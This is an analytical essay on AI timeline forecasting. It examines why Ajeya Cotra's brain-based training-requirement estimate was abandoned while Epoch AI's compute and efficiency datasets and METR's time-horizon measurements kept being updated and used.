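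By 2026 Cotra worked at METR, and her forecasts no longer relied on comparisons with the brain. That January she predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. In February METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks in the set that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

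She also returned to her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, which other forecasters had told her was rather high. She still thought it more likely to happen in three to five years, but could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out sooner. In a February interview with 80,000 Hours, she said there was a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 would be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers.

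### An error that someone could have found

The largest known error in the 2020 forecast is in algorithmic efficiency, which researchers could have measured better at the time. The 2024 study that gave the threefold rate used language models going back to 2012, so much of its data existed when Cotra was writing. She spent her time on brain-based estimates, which more work could not have verified, and took the efficiency trend from one paper.

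But better measurement might not have been enough. In 2022, Hobbhahn and the tournament's superforecasters gave doubling times close to Hernandez and Brown's and about twice as long as the one Epoch AI later reported. Most people who thought about the question before 2024 relied on the same image-classification record.

We should also expect the largest known error to be in a trend, because errors in trends are easier to find. Researchers can find an error in the efficiency rate by training more models, and Cotra could find one in her time-horizon forecast within weeks, but they have no similar check on the requirement.

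## Does the difference in measurability explain why the datasets outlasted the model?

Errors in the trends are easier to find than errors in the training requirement, which may partly explain why forecasters kept the trend data and moved away from the requirement. But they kept more of Cotra's model than this explanation suggests.

### What forecasters dropped

Forecasters certainly dropped Cotra's date. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He says that people who still give later dates mostly expect today's methods to prove fruitless, which is the opposite of what Cotra assumed.

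The rest of the model lasted better. In 2022 Hobbhahn, one of Epoch AI's seven founding members, called the model "currently the canonical model that many people refer to". He disagreed with many of its values, so he changed them and kept the framework. Davidson's takeoff model and GATE reused the brain-based requirement, while the AI Futures Project dropped it and kept the projection of effective compute.

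Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, still used the evolution anchor in 2024, as an upper bound on the training requirement. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an interview with Filan (2024), he said he thought 1e26 FLOP was too little, because developers had nearly reached it. He thought 1e40 was too much, because it would be enough to rerun evolution, and researchers can probably do better than evolution did. He had no strong opinion about the range between, and guessed that his probability was spread fairly evenly from 1e26 to 1e36.

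Some people also use the anchors without relying on the median date. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the weaknesses people have pointed out to him but still finds the method useful. A wrong median matters little to someone who only wants to limit the range of plausible dates.

Cotra's own trend figures did not last, though. Epoch AI did not exist when she wrote her report, and she extrapolated spending, prices and efficiency herself. Forecasters have since replaced all of these figures with measurements that Epoch AI and others keep updating. Where they have replaced her estimate of the training requirement, they have used other guesses. The question is why researchers built a lasting record of the trends but never built one for the requirement.

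### Where the data came from

Sevilla told Filan that the database grew out of his frustration, as a doctoral student, that people discussed AI progress without many numbers. In 2018 OpenAI had published a post on training compute, but very little had followed it. He and a colleague, Pablo Villalobos, began listing about a hundred important machine learning papers, with the size of each model and the resources used to train it.

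Open Philanthropy then asked Sevilla to help develop its own models of AI progress and funded his side projects, as he explains in Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*. Cotra's employer therefore also paid for some of the early data work.

Epoch AI's founding statement, *Announcing Epoch*, names Davidson as an adviser. It planned for data on trends to supply values for forecasting models, and for the models to show which trends were most worth measuring. The data and the forecasts began with the same backer and some of the same people, so rivalry doesn't explain why the datasets outlasted the model.

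### Five possible explanations

Sevilla, Cotra and the AI Futures researchers have all explained some of their choices, but none of them says that the data lasted longer because people could measure it, so that claim is an inference. The closest statement is Epoch AI's 2022 contrast between the affordability question and the harder question of the training requirement. Epoch AI wrote this when people were still using both halves of the forecast, so it compares their difficulty and doesn't explain what happened later. For Davidson's model and GATE, the AI Futures researchers describe what the modellers kept but not why.

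There are at least four other explanations, and each one predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Measurability | Researchers keep updating quantities they can measure and give up on those they can't |
| Separability | People who disagree about what TAI requires use the same growth rates |
| Other users | People who don't forecast TAI want the data and help to pay for it |
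| Institutions | A quantity lasts if an organisation pays staff to maintain it, measurable or not |
| Implausible date | Forecasters drop the parts of the model that made the date wrong |

### Measurable quantities that nobody kept up

The database has grown, as we would expect if measurability explains why it lasted. Epoch AI's first dataset covered just over a hundred models, and its database now lists more than 3,200, going back to 1950. Anyone can reuse the data.

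Arguments about the training requirement did not accumulate the way the trend data did. Cotra told Filan in 2021 that almost all the criticism she received was about the weights on the anchors. Some people thought the lifetime anchor would be enough, and others thought nothing less than the evolution anchor would be. Neither group could settle the disagreement by collecting more data. Hobbhahn, Cotra and Crox all later revised the requirement, and each arrived at a different figure.

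But a measurable trend still needs someone to keep measuring it, and researchers had measured some trends and then stopped. OpenAI's 2018 post is one example. Epoch AI found in 2022 that the post's trend may already have been breaking when it was published. Another example is Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which ended with a model from 2019. In 2022, a commenter on Cotra's *Two year update* wrote that the study still seemed to be the only source on algorithmic progress in machine learning.

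Estimating a model's training compute takes a lot of work, which Sevilla compares to a detective's. For example, Google did not publish the training compute of Gemini Ultra, so Epoch AI's staff estimated it in two ways. They guessed how many chips Google had used and for how long. They also used models whose compute they knew to work out how much compute a model would need to match Gemini's benchmark scores. The two estimates were similar, and they settled on about 5e25 FLOP, though Sevilla said this could be wrong by a factor of five. A volunteer could make one such estimate, but keeping up with thousands of models takes an organisation.

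Cotra's report had no such organisation behind it. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, it was still a draft of over 200 pages, and probably few people had read all of it. Cotra revised her numbers in a post and later moved to METR. Nobody seems to have been responsible for maintaining the report.

Institutions can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI worked on both the measurable trends and the training requirement. Its founding mission was to clarify "when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed", and its researchers proposed their own training requirement in the direct approach. But when Filan asked about those figures in 2024, Sevilla cautioned against taking them very seriously, because nobody understood well which abilities appear at which scale.

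A year later, in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla gave the mission as improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI. He described the work as data collection, benchmarks, model evaluations, and commissioned research, and did not mention estimating the training requirement.

Epoch AI remained interested in the question behind the requirement. Sevilla told Filan that it started its benchmarking programme partly to find out what a model trained with 1e28 FLOP would be able to do. Its staff moved from guessing how much computation a distant ability would take to measuring what existing models could do with the computation they had. This is good evidence for the measurability explanation, because the same organisation shifted its effort to the part of the question it could measure.

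### People who disagree about TAI

Separability would explain why people with very different views of AI can use the same data. Sevilla says Epoch AI's own staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society, and that the organisation takes no side. Hobbhahn left to found Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Another founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, a company that creates data for automating people's work. They can all agree on how fast training compute has grown without settling their differences about the future.

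Analysts can also make useful forecasts from the trends without choosing a training requirement. In 2025, for example, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would have used more than 1e26 FLOP by 2030. Its central estimate was 235, with 61 if investment stalled and 528 if investors became convinced that widespread automation was close.

But the training requirement is also easy to separate from the rest of the forecast. Davidson took it out of Cotra's model and combined it with a different account of how AI progresses. Hadshar kept the requirement and put in the tournament's trends. If being easy to separate were enough for a part to spread, the requirement and the trends should have spread equally well.

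The measured trends are useful to more people than the estimated training requirement. An electricity company may want to know that training compute is growing 4× or 5× a year. A requirement of 3e34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is useful only to someone who forecasts TAI and accepts the comparison with the brain.

### Readers who don't forecast TAI

According to *Announcing Epoch*, the statistics website Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD had all featured the first dataset by the middle of 2022, only months after its release. Hobbhahn was still calling Cotra's model canonical that year, so the data had this audience before her date fell out of favour. The host of Hear This Idea says that Epoch's report on compute trends was the first citation in Google's announcement of a new AI service.

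Some of these readers became clients. By 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had repeatedly paid Epoch AI for work to inform its policy, and ARIA, a British research funding agency, had commissioned work on compute trends. Epoch AI also worked with the Electric Power Research Institute on AI's energy demand, and its partners included hardware makers and investment firms.

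Sevilla writes in *What is Epoch?* that clients receive private reports while the public usually gets the data, and that the profits subsidise the public work. People who want the data for their own purposes therefore pay for some of its upkeep, which connects the explanation based on other users with the one based on institutions.

Economists have been slower to take an interest. Sevilla told Filan in 2024 that he was disappointed by how little mainstream economists had studied what happens when computers can do the work of people. Epoch AI had done much of the economic modelling he described.

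Lawmakers have used training compute more directly. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 1e25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". An American executive order on AI, since revoked, placed extra requirements on models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. Sevilla thinks compute suits regulators because it matters a great deal to AI development and they can count it and prevent people from getting it.

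There is less evidence that lawmakers relied on Epoch AI's data. Sevilla told Filan he had "a big suspicion" that American officials had looked at it. He thought they had seen that no model had yet reached 1e26 FLOP and that companies might try within a year, but he didn't know how they had chosen that threshold. The thresholds show that governments want compute figures, which supports the explanation based on other users, but they don't show that governments used this dataset.

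A legal threshold is like the training requirement in that somebody picks a number of FLOP at which an important change is supposed to happen, without having measured where it does. If Sevilla's suspicion is right, officials chose the legal threshold by looking at the trend. They can also change it later, and the growth of training compute gives them a reason to.

The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. If training compute keeps growing 4.6× a year, as in Epoch AI's central projection, a threshold would have to rise about 2,000-fold (4.6^5) from 2025 to 2030 to keep pace with the largest runs. Regulators will need new figures every year to judge whether their threshold still makes sense. A forecaster who has accepted a training requirement of 3e34 FLOP has much less need for updates.

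### What the implausible date explains

People stopped quoting 2050 because the date was implausible, but that does not explain well what happened to the rest of the model. The strongest evidence is in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which replaced the brain-based requirement and explained why. It says that forecasting from the brain seemed to have "a surprisingly good track record", and it does not give bad dates as a reason for the change.

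Their main examples were Kurzweil, Moravec and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. The praise is generous to Moravec, who later moved his 2010 date to 2040. But the forecasters thought highly of the method, so they clearly dropped the brain comparison because they considered benchmark trends better evidence by 2025.

A forecaster who disagreed with Cotra's date could also have corrected it by changing only the trends. The efficiency trend was the part that failed, and if forecasters had dropped only that, they would have kept the training requirement.

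Forecasters corrected the trend, and some dropped the training requirement, although nobody had shown that it was wrong. We would expect this if the difference in measurability explained why the datasets outlasted the model. Doubting the requirement doesn't give anyone a better value for it, so people may lose interest in it or choose another method.

### GATE, efficiency and time horizons

GATE doesn't fit this pattern. Epoch AI was unusually well placed to know how weak the evidence for the training requirement was, but it still built GATE on a brain-based estimate of it. Sevilla told Filan in 2024 that Epoch AI was building a model to connect compute trends with the economy, and that he hoped its pictures of the future would be at least illustrative, if not realistic. A model that relates computation to automation needs some figure for how much computation full automation takes. A rough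 figure may be good enough for an illustration, especially if users can change it.

So forecasters may keep a guess about a quantity they can't measure when their model needs a number for it. The AI Futures team could stop basing the training requirement on the brain because they were willing to base it on METR's time horizons, first published in the same year as GATE.

Algorithmic efficiency doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because recent estimates of its growth range from about 2× to 50× a year and most compute-based forecasts use one of them anyway. If forecasters required precision, they would have stopped using efficiency too. They probably still use it because people can keep collecting evidence about it.

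Sevilla gave Filan the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had used modern methods to train a model equivalent to GPT-2 for about $700. Karpathy guessed that the original had cost about $100,000 in 2019, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year over five years, partly because of cheaper hardware. Other researchers could repeat this for a similar sum, but nobody can run a comparable experiment to check how much computation evolution performed.

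People also tend to quote efficiency as a single number, which hides its uncertainty. When Filan asked which figures a listener should memorise, Sevilla recommended 4× a year for training compute and 3× for efficiency, and gave no range for either.

A measurable series can be replaced too. In several forecasts, time horizons have replaced training compute as the best-known series. They are closer to what forecasters want to know because they describe what AI can do. Measuring them also takes less help from developers, since METR can measure a horizon without knowing how a model was trained.

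Cotra also wanted something measurable, and told Filan that the brain anchors made the question "at least a little bit more measurable" than it was for people who extrapolated AI's abilities. METR later gave those people a unit that many of them accept and that researchers can use to measure each new model. Measurability helps explain both why forecasters first adopted the brain anchors and why some later gave them up.

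Some forecasters who adopted time horizons still use compute data. Modelling a possible slowdown in the AI Futures forecast still requires the compute trend, so the forecast has a new endpoint but the same growth rates, as separability predicts. In most of its simulations, however, software improvements account for most of the progress towards AGI, so the forecast relies heavily on efficiency, the trend researchers can measure least well.

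### Explanations the evidence can't separate

The effects of separability and outside demand are hard to distinguish, because regulators and energy companies can use figures that require no opinion about TAI. Finding out which mattered more would require a quantity with only one of these properties, and Cotra's forecast has no such input.

Measurability and outside demand are a little easier to distinguish, because algorithmic efficiency has few users outside forecasting. Legal thresholds are based on the FLOP a developer used, without adjusting for better algorithms, and someone planning a power station needs to know how many chips it will supply. Epoch AI's description of its model database lists training compute, parameters, dataset size, cost and hardware, but not efficiency, which different groups have estimated in separate studies.

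This comparison suggests that forecasters will keep using a quantity if researchers can measure it, but that an organisation is more likely to maintain a regular record of it if people other than forecasters also want one. However, efficiency is also much harder to measure than training compute, which could explain the difference even if outside demand had no effect.
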